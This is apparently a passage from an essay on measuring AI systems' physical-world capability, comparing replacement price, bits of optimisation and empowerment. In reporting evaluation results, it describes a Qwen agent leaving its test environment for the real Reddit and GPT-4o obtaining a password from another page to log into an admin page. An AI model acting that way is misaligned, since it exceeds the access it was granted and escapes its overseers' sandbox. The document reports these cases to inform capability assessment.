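DragonGod thought that money was already a good measure for human infrastructure. One way to extend it to physical acts is to use the replacement price, the lowest price at which somebody could get the same physical result without the system. This differs from the result's market value, since a contractor could quote a price for grinding a hill into identical grey cubes even though nobody wants the cubes.

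Replacement price works well for ordinary work. If a labourer costs $30 an hour and lifting the ball takes three seconds, the lift is worth 2.5 cents. If assembling a watch takes a watchmaker eight hours at $50 an hour, the assembly is worth $400, or 16,000 times the lift. Price ranks these two tasks correctly, where energy did not, because it includes skill, care and time, and because a buyer won't pay as much for a random heap of gears as for a working watch. It also puts brewing chemicals, breeding bacteria and welding on one scale. Tests that score AI systems on real freelance jobs use a similar idea for computer work. Replacement price also passes the goal-swap test, because the calculation doesn't refer to the system's goals.

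The replacement price of a forest fire is close to zero, because starting one costs no more than a match and a bus fare. The cost of restoring the forest is a more sensible measure. If replanting costs $2,000 a hectare, restoring a thousand hectares costs $2 million, not counting damage to houses or people's health. But this restoration price is too low for the watch, which is quick and cheap to take apart again. An assessor could use the higher of the two prices, which would rank the ball, the watch and the fire in a reasonable order.

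The combination fails in other cases. If someone stirs a bucket of black sand into a bucket of white sand, separating the grains would cost a great deal, although hardly anything has happened. To exclude such cases, an assessor has to decide which changes are worth reversing. That judgement comes from people rather than the system under test, so it doesn't violate goal independence, but it means the price is no longer a purely physical measure.

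Money is also a poor measure of results that nobody can currently sell, which include most of the new abilities that an assessor would want to catch. Taking the Sun apart is an extreme example, since there is no market for stars. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy needed would cost about $3 × 10³³, which is more than 10¹⁹ times the world's annual output. This number doesn't mean much, because a price describes what it costs to buy a bit more of something that people already trade, and an order this large would change every price in the calculation.

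Prices also fall once machines can do the work, and a measure of capability should not fall just because capable systems have become common. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also by Binder, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. If the robot lasts five years, its purchase price comes to less than 70 cents per hour of work. Competition would push the price of lifting down towards that level, and every lifting robot's score would drop by a factor of about forty, although none had become weaker.

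An assessor could freeze the price list at some date before the machines arrived. Economists do something similar when they correct for inflation, with discouraging results. Epoch AI points out that under full automation real GDP growth could fall even while growth was explosive "in every intuitive sense of the term". One reason is that statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a product that becomes almost free nearly drops out of the total, however much of it the machines make. A frozen price list avoids this problem, but it has no prices for anything invented after its date.

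Money is hardest to use as a measure when nobody pays for the harm. If a factory poisons a river, no invoice records the damage, so economists have to estimate it from surveys, medical bills or the prices of nearby houses. These methods work tolerably for harms such as a summer of smoke, but they are of little use for the loss of a species or a large part of the human population, because no supplier can restore either at any price.

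## Bits of optimisation, or how unlikely the outcome was

Energy totals don't measure how few arrangements of a watch's parts work, and prices reflect this rarity only while people still pay watchmakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring it directly in *Optimization*, a blog post from September 2008. His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, almost none of whose possible arrangements is a car. Even if someone shuffled only the air conditioner's parts, it would nearly always stop working. Yudkowsky suggested rating whatever process produced the car by how small a target it had hit.

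### Computing the score

To calculate optimisation power, an assessor lists the possible outcomes and ranks them by the agent's preferences. The next step is to add up the baseline probability of everything ranked at least as high as the outcome that actually happened. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that total:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

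With eight equally likely outcomes ranked from best to worst, the best scores −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst zero. Without the ranking, any sequence of 30 coin flips would score 30 bits, because each particular sequence has a probability of about one in a billion.

Suppose the hundred parts of a watch fit together in only one order. There are 100! possible orders, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, so if the baseline is a random order, the correct one scores log₂(100!), which is about 525 bits. A robot arm that puts a 100 g ball on the best of eight equally likely shelves scores 3 bits. An agent that moves a star to the best of eight equally likely places also scores 3 bits, even though the star is about 10³¹ times heavier, because the formula doesn't include mass.

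The main advantage of bits is that one unit covers every kind of act. A chemist who finds the one compound in a million that works scores about 20 bits, and so does a machine that places a crystal in the one position in a million that works. Unlike a score in joules, the score rises with precision. Scores for independent tasks can also be added. An agent that lands in the top quarter of outcomes on one task scores 2 bits, and one that also lands in the top eighth on another scores 3 more, for a total of 5 bits, or a one-in-32 outcome.

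The score can also reveal a capable system that nobody understands. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up from October 2008, describes the score as how surprised we should be by the result if there were no optimiser. A very high score is therefore evidence of an optimiser, whether that is a neural network, a person or natural selection.

Because bits add up, an arm that puts 175 balls on the right shelves, one after another, scores 175 × 3 = 525 bits, the same as an arm that assembles the watch. The two results are equally unlikely to happen by luck, but most people would say the watchmaking arm can do more.

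### Whose preferences count

The formula needs a ranking of outcomes, and if it uses the agent's own ranking, the score depends on the agent's goal. Stuart Armstrong gave an example. A machine whose goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet, and which does so, gets a high score. An otherwise identical machine whose goal is to compose the sonnet while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy gets a low score, because it can't get there. The second machine has the same abilities and is arguably more dangerous, yet it scores lower, so the measure fails the goal-swap test.

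To measure optimisation, an observer also has to work out what the agent wants. Yudkowsky proposed treating the agent's preferences as a hypothesis. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the agent's power, then checks whether the two together predict what happens next. The hypothesis is worth keeping if it shortens the description of events by more than the hypothesis's own length. A commenter objected that, without narrow assumptions about which preferences are possible, any behaviour could count as optimising something. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, so their past behaviour helps to predict their future behaviour.

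He also thought that an observer could sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. Someone who found alien machinery wired with flexible, high-temperature superconducting cables could tell that the cables were an excellent way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. This helps with finished artefacts, but less with assessing an AI system before its release, when it usually hasn't built anything yet.

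An assessor could instead choose the ranking, instruct every system to pursue it, and count the bits. This passes the goal-swap test as long as each system really tries, but the result covers only performance on that ranking. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter suggested trying all possible goals and keeping the highest score, but immediately noted that everything would then appear to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics, and to achieve it perfectly. A rock that stays put, for example, would get an enormous score on the goal of being exactly where it is.

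McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to measure intelligence without a supplied goal. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's established theoretical measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. McCane objects that someone has to specify the rewards, and proposes deriving them from the environment itself. This reduces the arbitrary choice but doesn't remove it, because the derivation needs a rule for counting resources, and that rule encodes a bias about what is simple.

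### Unlikely compared with what?

The baseline affects the score even more than the ranking does. If the forest has a one in fifty chance of burning anyway, as assumed earlier, an arsonist who makes sure that it burns scores log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. In a wet region where the chance is one in a million, the same act scores 20 bits. The first arsonist scores less than a robot that puts two balls on the right shelves. An assessor who counted "burns" and "stands" as equally likely would score the fire at one bit, less than the score for placing one ball. This violates the requirement that no serious act should score as trivial.

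Taking a star apart presents the opposite difficulty, because nobody has a baseline probability for it. If an assessor assigns it a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰, it scores 332 bits, well below the watch. It scores higher than the watch only if the assessor picks a probability below about one in 10¹⁵⁸, and we could not determine by observation which probability is right.

The score also depends on how finely the assessor describes the outcomes. The watch scores 525 bits for the order of its parts, but about 8,000 bits for their exact placement, under the earlier assumptions. Similarly, a machine designed to print the smallest number it can will print zero, which scores 33 bits if its printer can handle ten digits and 66 bits if it can handle twenty. The machine does nothing cleverer in the second case, but it could have printed more numbers that were worse than zero.

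Physics supplies a neutral baseline for the ball, but using it turns the measure back into a count of joules, with the same faults. Heat jostles a ball in thermal equilibrium with a room, and the probability of finding the ball at least a height h above the floor is e^(−mgh/kT), where mgh is the energy needed to lift it, and k and T are as in Landauer's formula. For 100 g, one metre and 300 K, the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is about 3.4 × 10²⁰ bits, which is the energy of the lift divided by Landauer's minimum for one bit. The 525 bits for ordering the watch parts are negligible by comparison.

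A more practical suggestion is to get the baseline from a controlled experiment, for example by setting up the same untidy room many times, with and without a robot. Suppose the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy when left alone. A robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. The probability describes the room without the robot, so learning more about the robot doesn't change it. This answers some critics' objection that the score shouldn't depend on probabilities, since a sufficiently well-informed observer would know that the robot was going to tidy the room and wouldn't be surprised.

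Running trials to estimate the baseline only works for small scores. An 11-bit score, or a baseline of one in 2,048, takes at least a few thousand trials. A 30-bit score would take billions, and a 525-bit score would take more than anyone could ever run. For the acts that matter most to a risk assessor, the baseline has to come from a model, and two reasonable models can differ by hundreds of bits.

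*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post from a research camp on AI safety, proposes comparing each agent with a fixed reference agent, which might do nothing or follow some standard routine. This at least makes the choice of reference explicit. The post also notes that someone has to choose when to measure the outcome. The forest is ash a day after the fire, but two centuries later it may be hard to distinguish from a forest that never burned, and most of the arsonist's bits will have disappeared.

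### Time, effort and easy buttons

The formula doesn't include the time or resources the agent used. A commenter objected in 2008 that the best "optimiser" would then usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and picks the best. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, and called the result intelligence. Evolution scores low on this measure because it needed a whole planet and billions of years to produce what engineers are starting to match with far less.

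The same complaint came up in the comments on Armstrong's post, and a commenter who appears to be Armstrong defended the measure. The commenter argued that resource limits already affect the score, because an AI that somebody is going to smash in a year will achieve nothing if it spends the year on exhaustive search. This works if the score belongs to a complete system with its hardware, power supply and deadline. The commenter conceded that it doesn't work for an algorithm considered on its own, but that matters little for physical-world capability, since an assessor wants to know about a complete system with a deadline anyway. Dividing by resources would do more harm, because the score would then measure efficiency instead of capability.

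Another way to account for the resources a system uses is to fix a target score and report the least a model needs to reach it, as described by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. For the watch, an assessor might report that one arm needs an hour and another needs a week. This method can't compare systems that all fail, because there is no finite amount to report for an arm that never succeeds.

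Armstrong objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by luck, not how good it is. He argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human plan but only slightly better. One commenter replied that the small gain comes from the problem. If half of all possible solutions are already 99% as good as the best one, a single bit gets you into that half, and the next hundred bits can't improve the result much. That seems right, but it means an assessor can't judge danger from bits alone. A system that could grind a pebble into one particular shape, correct to the nearest atom, would score very high, though nobody cares about the result.

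Another commenter compared finding a number that completes a sum with finding values that satisfy a long logical formula. The assessor can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Solving either one then counts as the same number of bits. But a pocket calculator can solve the first at once, while no known method solves problems of the second kind efficiently in general, and a machine that could do so would be vastly more capable than the calculator.

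The score depends on the baseline, as the two buttons described earlier show, one for the best possible world and one for a taco. Suppose that, left to chance, the best world has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and a result at least as good as the taco has a probability of one in a thousand. Pressing the first button then scores 1,000 bits and pressing the second scores about 10, though both take the same movement of a finger. If the baseline is instead somebody pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit. A result at least as good as the taco is then certain, so the taco scores 0, and the difference between the buttons falls from about 990 bits to 1.

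Both baselines are sensible. The first measures how much the agent and the button can achieve together, and the second measures how much the agent's choice contributed. For assessing capability, the first is probably better when the system will keep its access to the button, and the second when comparing systems with the same access. Yudkowsky deliberately ignored effort, since a problem that is hard for one mind can be trivial for another. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out at the time that wealth also lets people achieve unlikely things.

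### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Several people have tried to use utilities instead. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calculates what share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best supplies 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability lowers that share to about a third and raises the score to 1.58 bits, although nothing real has changed.

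Alex Altair, who also works on the theory of optimisation, tentatively suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the starting expected utility. An action that raises expected utility from 2 to 5 would score 1.5. But the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, and if we add 100 to every utility, the same action scores 3/102, or about 0.03.

This is why mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down formal conditions, and why it was disappointing that those conditions give back expected utility. In their short proof, the averaging condition implies that an action's score is the probability-weighted average of the scores of the individual outcomes. Rescaling or shifting the utilities can't change an outcome's score, because one of the possible actions makes that outcome certain, and that action's total score would change too.

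The condition that an action with higher expected utility always scores higher implies that the outcome scores rank every gamble as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So the outcome scores are the agent's utilities on a different scale. The condition that an unchanged expected utility scores zero then fixes the zero at the baseline. The continuity condition only ensures that the unit doesn't jump when the inputs change slightly.

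This result does not apply to Yudkowsky's measure, because the measure violates three of the conditions. An example shows how serious the violations are. The same three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. A safe action guarantees the middle outcome, while a risky action gives an even chance of the worst and the best.

| Action | Expected utility | Expected bits |
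|---|---|---|
| Safe: certainly the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 |
| Doing nothing: the baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Risky: even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

Bits rank the three options in exactly the wrong order. The risky action is worse for the agent than doing nothing, but it gets the most bits because the logarithm gives a rare success a high score and doesn't account for how bad the failures are.

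An agent that does nothing also scores bits, because some outcome always happens and it usually ranks above a few others. If the outcomes are very finely divided, an idle agent averages 1.44 bits per task. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how people can lose control to an AI adviser, sets two conditions that rule this out: a measure of power must reflect steering rather than luck, and it must be exactly zero when the adviser's messages have no effect. Subtracting the idle average from Yudkowsky's score would bring an idle agent's average score to zero, but the risky action would still score higher than the safe one.

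A change in preference too small to notice can also shift the score by a full bit. If we raise the middle outcome's utility from 3 towards 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58.

The theorem allows any unit that varies smoothly with the baseline and the utilities, and some units are informative. A commenter on related work suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. An arsonist who cares only about whether the forest burns, and who raises the probability from one in fifty to certainty, scores exactly 7. This score gives information that "expected utility rose by 0.98" doesn't, though it is still expected utility in a particular unit. The theorem also doesn't cover measures that have no utility function.

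One reader questioned the conditions with an example. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under the conditions, taking the job must involve more optimisation, although the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may only want to credit useful optimisation, and that how well people do is some guide to how many options they had. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to measure optimisation, but the reader seems right if the aim is to measure capability, because someone who can commit a robbery and escape has a capability worth knowing about even if it pays badly.

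### Crediting only the least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant's proposal ranks the three options correctly. It scores an agent by the smallest disturbance that would have done as well, and measures that disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. For a baseline p and an alternative q, the divergence is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they become more different.

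The safe action has an expected utility of 3. The smallest change to the baseline that reaches 3 moves half of the worst outcome's probability to the best one, so the probabilities go from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The safe action's score is the divergence between the two distributions, ⅓ × log₂ 2 + ⅓ × log₂(⅔), or 0.14 bits. The action also makes the outcome certain, but this doesn't raise its score, because the same expected utility can be reached without certainty. Doing nothing scores zero. For an action that makes things worse, the proposal subtracts the size of the smallest change that would undo the loss, so the risky action scores −0.02.

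The proposal keeps the other five conditions, but without averaging, only a whole set of probabilities can be scored, not a single outcome. An assessor who has seen a robot arm assemble one watch can't score the arm without also knowing how often it fails. This is inconvenient but perhaps also good, since one success may have been luck.

| Measure | Continuous | Ignores unit | Ignores zero point | Zero for no gain | More utility scores higher | Averages |
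|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Altair | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Garrabrant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

A second peculiarity is that the score rises steeply as the outcome approaches certainty. An arsonist who raises the chance of fire from 2% to 98% scores 5.4 bits, one who raises it to 99.9% scores 9.6, and one who makes it certain scores infinity. Swapping p and q in the formula removes the infinity and gives 5.6 bits for a certain fire, which matches Yudkowsky's figure. The proposal allows other notions of disturbance, so it can avoid this problem, but the choice between them is one more that can change the score.

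With p and q swapped, the smallest change from the baseline that reaches a given expected utility multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by e^(ku), where u is the outcome's utility, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of an optimiser and calls k its optimising power. At k = 0, the baseline is unchanged. At k = 1, the outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 have probabilities of about 1%, 27% and 72%, and as k increases further, the probability of the best outcome approaches 100%.

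Keeping power, k, separate from the goal lets one hold k fixed and swap the utilities, but an assessor couldn't use k as a score to compare systems. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change what the agent wants, yet k = 1 then puts more than 99.99% of the probability on the best outcome. The definition also allows an optimiser that goes straight to the best outcome at any k above zero. In this work, k serves to show what happens as power grows. At a railway junction with two switches, an agent that values three of the four settings as people do, but ranks the crash highest, will eventually cause the crash as k grows.

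### Bits lost on the way to the target

Most physical acts reach their target through a chain of steps. A motor turns a wrist, the wrist moves a match, and the match heats some grass. John Wentworth proved that bits of optimisation can only stay the same or fall along such a chain. He measured the bits at each step by again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the probabilities when the optimiser is in place and the probabilities under a reference.

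The optimiser changes only its own outputs, so the physics that leads from one step to the next is the same with or without that change. The divergence for two neighbouring steps taken together therefore equals the divergence at the first step, because the link between them adds nothing. It also equals the divergence at the second step plus a remainder that can't be negative, so the second step can't have more bits than the first. One reader recognised this as a textbook result closely related to the second law of thermodynamics.

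One example in Wentworth's discussion is an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second, so a player can enter 36 million bits in an hour. Any outcome the player can bring about in that hour would have had a probability of at least one in 2^36,000,000 with random inputs. Another reader objected that this assumes the reference is random key presses. When real players walk away, the game receives no key presses, and compared with that reference, a single deliberate key press can count as infinitely many bits, which makes the limit uninformative.

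Even with random inputs as the reference, the limit is loose for robots. An arm with seven joints that takes a 16-bit command for each joint a thousand times a second receives 112,000 bits per second. At that rate, it receives the 525 bits for a watch in about five thousandths of a second. Most arms can't make watches, so something other than the number of possible commands must be limiting them.

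The theorem is more informative about the fire. Suppose the reference is an arsonist who strikes the match with probability one half. Deciding to strike it then counts as one bit. Bits measure how much the agent selected, and the fire's spread adds no selection, so burning the forest can't count for more than one bit, however large the forest is. The exact figure is 0.97 bits, because there was a small chance of fire even without the match.

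A commenter gave a more extreme example, in which someone sends a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. By this measure, the sender has done very little optimisation. The reply accepted the example and added that the sender couldn't choose the superintelligence's aims without supplying more bits. Distinguishing between causing an enormous change and choosing that change is useful, but a risk assessor needs to know about both. A measure that counts only choice would give a reassuringly low score to a system that can start something it can't direct.

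A related result limits how many bits an agent can apply without looking. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2004 that the disorder an agent removes can't exceed the information its actions carry about the initial state plus the most disorder a blind agent could remove. Suppose the watch parts start in a random order and an arm can only move them from place to place. A blind arm removes no disorder, since shuffling a random order gives another random order. To get the parts into the one correct order every time, the arm's movements must carry at least 525 bits about where the parts were. A 2026 extension sets a similar limit for agents that push the world towards chosen probabilities rather than just towards order.

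This gives the watch's score a physical meaning. As well as measuring how unlikely the outcome was, the score is the minimum amount of information that the arm's sensors must supply. An engineer could check that amount, unlike the baseline for taking a star apart.

### Counting bits in working AI systems

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) offers a way to score tests of tool-using AI systems in bits. The score is the length of the hint a system needs to reproduce a target, such as a chess move or a protein with the right properties. A better system needs a shorter hint. If any acceptable result will do, the hint can simply be the number of a random attempt that succeeds. Specifying one successful attempt among 1,024 takes 10 bits, plus one more to identify the kind of hint.

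The length of the hint is more informative than an ordinary success rate on hard tasks, where two systems may both fail almost every time even though one has narrowed the possibilities far more than the other. An assessor could use it to notice progress towards a dangerous physical skill before any system succeeds.

Qin and Zhang's scores hold only for a fixed task, set of tools, budget and standard for what counts as a match, and the two don't claim to have found an absolute scale. The value of adding a tool can even depend on which tools the system already had. The numbered-attempt method also requires that each attempt can be repeated with exactly the same result. That is possible in software but not in a workshop, where a screw that slips on one attempt may hold on the next.

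## Empowerment, or how many futures an agent can choose between

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens later. It compares the agent's possible actions with one another, so it does not need a ranking of outcomes or a baseline that describes the world without the agent. Optimisation power needs both, and both are hard to supply.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted a quantity that any animal might benefit from increasing, and they noticed that a bacterium has more options when there is sugar around it, as does a chimpanzee with social status or a person with money in the bank. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having many legal moves is an advantage. A simple count of moves ignores the fact that two moves may lead to the same result, and that one move may lead to different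 results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues dealt with both problems by using channel capacity, a concept from Shannon's theory of communication. It is the most information a sender can reliably get through a channel, such as a telephone line. They treated the agent's actions as the message and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end.

### Working out the score

If A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state of the world after the last one, then

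empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an onlooker who doesn't know what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker finds out. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could mix its available actions.

Suppose a robot arm can drop a ball into any of four trays and never misses. To an onlooker who doesn't know the command, the four trays are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where the ball will land. Learning the command removes all of that uncertainty, so the arm's empowerment is 2 bits. Adding a second command for the first tray leaves empowerment unchanged. The review *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in any noiseless world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

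Now suppose the arm picks the wrong tray one time in ten, with each wrong tray equally likely. The onlooker still starts with 2 bits of uncertainty but has 0.63 bits left after learning the command, so the score falls to 1.37 bits. A system can produce varied results and have no empowerment. If the arm dropped balls at random whatever the command, every tray would still fill up, but learning the command would not reduce the onlooker's uncertainty, so the score would be zero.

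In this example, the arm reaches the maximum by using all four commands equally often, but other agents may need an unequal mix. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), by Jung, Polani and Stone, describes an agent with a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, they carry only 0.08 bits about the result. If it uses the last action half the time, they carry 1 bit, which reflects the agent's ability to choose between two futures. For noisy systems in general, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mix by repeated adjustment.

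### Why it looks promising

Empowerment's main attraction is that its formula contains no goal, so changing a robot's goals can't change its score. The same holds for versions in which the agent reacts to what it sees, such as the one in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as what an agent "can potentially do, not what it actually does", which is close to the definition of capability used here. Empowerment also applies to any system whose actions and results an assessor can describe with probabilities.

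Empowerment is of little interest unless it is connected to getting things done, and for a long time that connection was only a conjecture. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved part of it in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They gave each state a random value and measured how well an agent would do on average by choosing the best of its available behaviours. In worlds with discrete states, this average is always at least a fixed fraction of the agent's empowerment.

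This guarantees a minimum but not the correct ranking of agents. An agent with two perfectly reliable results scores 1 bit. A second agent has three possible results, gets the one it aims for 80% of the time, and otherwise gets either of the other two equally often, so it scores only 0.66 bits. Yet if we draw the value of each result from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the second agent gets 0.59 on average and the first gets 0.56, because the extra option adds slightly more value than the lower reliability takes away.

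### Estimating it for language-model agents

An assessor can estimate a form of empowerment by watching what a system does, without writing tasks that have right answers. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, ICML, 2026) tried this on AI models that read text and choose actions in several steps.

The EELMA estimator starts from records of what an agent saw, what it did next and what it saw some steps later. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get nearly the same list. EELMA then learns to pick the real later observation out of a batch that includes observations from other runs. It does this once given only the current observation, and once given the action as well. If knowing the action makes the real later observation much easier to pick out, the action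 had a lot of influence. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

The researchers first checked EELMA in text versions of two puzzles small enough to calculate empowerment directly. One was a five-by-five grid with boxes, some of them movable. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates for individual states agreed well with the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would mean that both methods ranked the states identically). When the researchers rephrased the descriptions in varied English, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting transitions directly.

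Agents with higher empowerment also tended to do better at the puzzles. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, and performance fell too.

Song and colleagues next tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out realistic errands. On three of the four sites, empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39, though the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached only 0.16. The drop suggests that the same empowerment score means different things in different environments.

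Here, a success earns less "reward" the more steps it takes. Empowerment agrees less closely with plain success rates. On the imitation Reddit site, o3 completed 17% of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, but o3's empowerment score was 0.39 bits and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.42. GPT-4o completed 14% and scored 0.71 bits.

The most instructive failures came from agents that had a lot of influence of the wrong kind. A model called Qwen scored high on the Reddit site partly because it left the test environment in 40% of its runs, mostly for the real Reddit. In τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, three sizes of Qwen ranked in the right order on airline tasks, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, but in the reverse order on retail tasks. All three failed nearly all the retail tasks, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, which counted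 as influence because they depended on the commands.

One experiment suggests a use in monitoring. The researchers turned off automatic login to a shop's administration page, and GPT-4o found the password on another page and logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. The researchers gave EELMA no information that logging in mattered, but its empowerment estimates averaged 0.15 bits for typing a valid password and −0.11 for typing an invalid one. (The estimates can be negative, although true empowerment can't.)

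None of these settings is physical. The agents moved symbols on a grid, moved disks described in text, and navigated pages in a browser. The results are therefore evidence that the estimation method works, but weak evidence about what a system could do in the physical world.

### What an agent could do and what it does

EELMA measures effective empowerment, which is calculated from the actions the agent actually chose. The capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined, also called potential empowerment, is instead calculated from the best possible mix of actions. Ji and colleagues compare potential empowerment to standing on a mountain peak with many trails leading down, and effective empowerment to walking down different trails.

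Potential and effective empowerment can differ greatly. An agent that could open any of eight web pages but always opens the first has a potential empowerment of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of zero, because its action never varies. An expert that always made the single best move towards one fixed goal would also have an effective empowerment of zero. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents many different goals, which made the agents act in different ways. Their estimator doesn't use the goals, but the score still depends on which ones the experimenters chose and how the agent responds to them. Giving a system a narrower goal can therefore lower its score without making it any less able, so effective empowerment fails the goal-swap test.

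Potential empowerment passes that test, but it can't distinguish a good controller from a bad one. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, treat it as a property of a body and its environment, and they warn that it isn't meant to score any particular controller. A robot arm has the same potential empowerment with an expert controller as with a hopeless one, because the same sequences of commands are available to both. That would suit someone buying a robot arm, but it is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what a new AI model adds to the arm.

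One solution is to treat the instructions, rather than the motor commands, as the message. An assessor could instruct the whole system, including its controller, to bring about each of many results, and measure how reliably the instruction can be inferred from the result. A skilled controller would then score higher than a poor one. This is close to individual power, which measures in bits how many goals an agent could attain.

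### Robots, real and simulated

Researchers have used empowerment on robots for years, mostly in simulation. Jung, Polani and Stone used a controller that repeatedly chose the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state. It swung a simulated pendulum up and balanced it upright, although nobody had programmed that as a goal. The upright position scores high because a small push there can send the pendulum to many different places. The method also worked on a simulated bicycle and a double pendulum.

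In 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of only one test of empowerment on a real robot, a proof of principle with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot moved its head in regular patterns, and the experimenters worked out how its actions affected its camera readings. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* made empowerment an objective for a controller that plans its movements as it goes, and *C-STEP* used empowerment to help mobile machines learn safely.

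All this work uses empowerment to steer a machine towards good positions, which only requires comparing the states of one machine. Comparing machines with different bodies, sensors and commands is harder, and we found no study that ranks physical robots by their empowerment.

### The test cases, a lamp and a dam

Empowerment scores an agent's choices rather than a single act, so each test case needs a list of what the agent could have done. The simplest list contains only doing the act and not doing it.

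| Test case | Do it or don't | A wider choice of results |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ball | 1 bit | 10 bits, for any of 1,024 heights |
| Assembling the watch | 1 bit | 525 bits, for any order of the hundred parts |
| Setting the forest alight | 0.93 bits | 4 bits, for fifteen starting points or no fire |
| Taking the star apart | 1 bit | 1,000 bits, for sending each thousandth of the material to one of two orbits |

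In the first column, the fire scores slightly lower than the rest because the forest has a one in fifty chance of burning even if the arsonist stays at home. When an agent has only two options, taking a star apart scores the same as lifting a ball.

The second column looks better because the watch scores well above the ball, which shows that the measure responds to fine control, and the star scores highest. But the star's score depends entirely on the assumption that the agent can direct a thousand separate portions. With ten portions, it would score 10 bits, the same as the ball. And a machine that could put the watch's parts in every order except the one that keeps time would also score 525 bits, because excluding one order has a negligible effect on the score.

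The low scores in the first column follow from a limit on the measure. An agent with k possible actions at each of n steps has kⁿ possible sequences. The result can't reveal more about the sequence than there was to know, so

empowerment ≤ n × log₂ k.

The limit also holds if the agent can react to what it sees, since each step still offers only k choices.

Imagine two switches, one for a lamp and one that opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. Each has two positions and can be set once, so n is 1, k is 2, and both switches score the maximum of 1 bit. Describing the flood in more detail, down to where each car ends up, doesn't raise the dam's score, because the person at the switch can choose only between flood and no flood. If the lamp instead has a dimmer with 1,024 settings, it scores 10 bits and outranks the dam.

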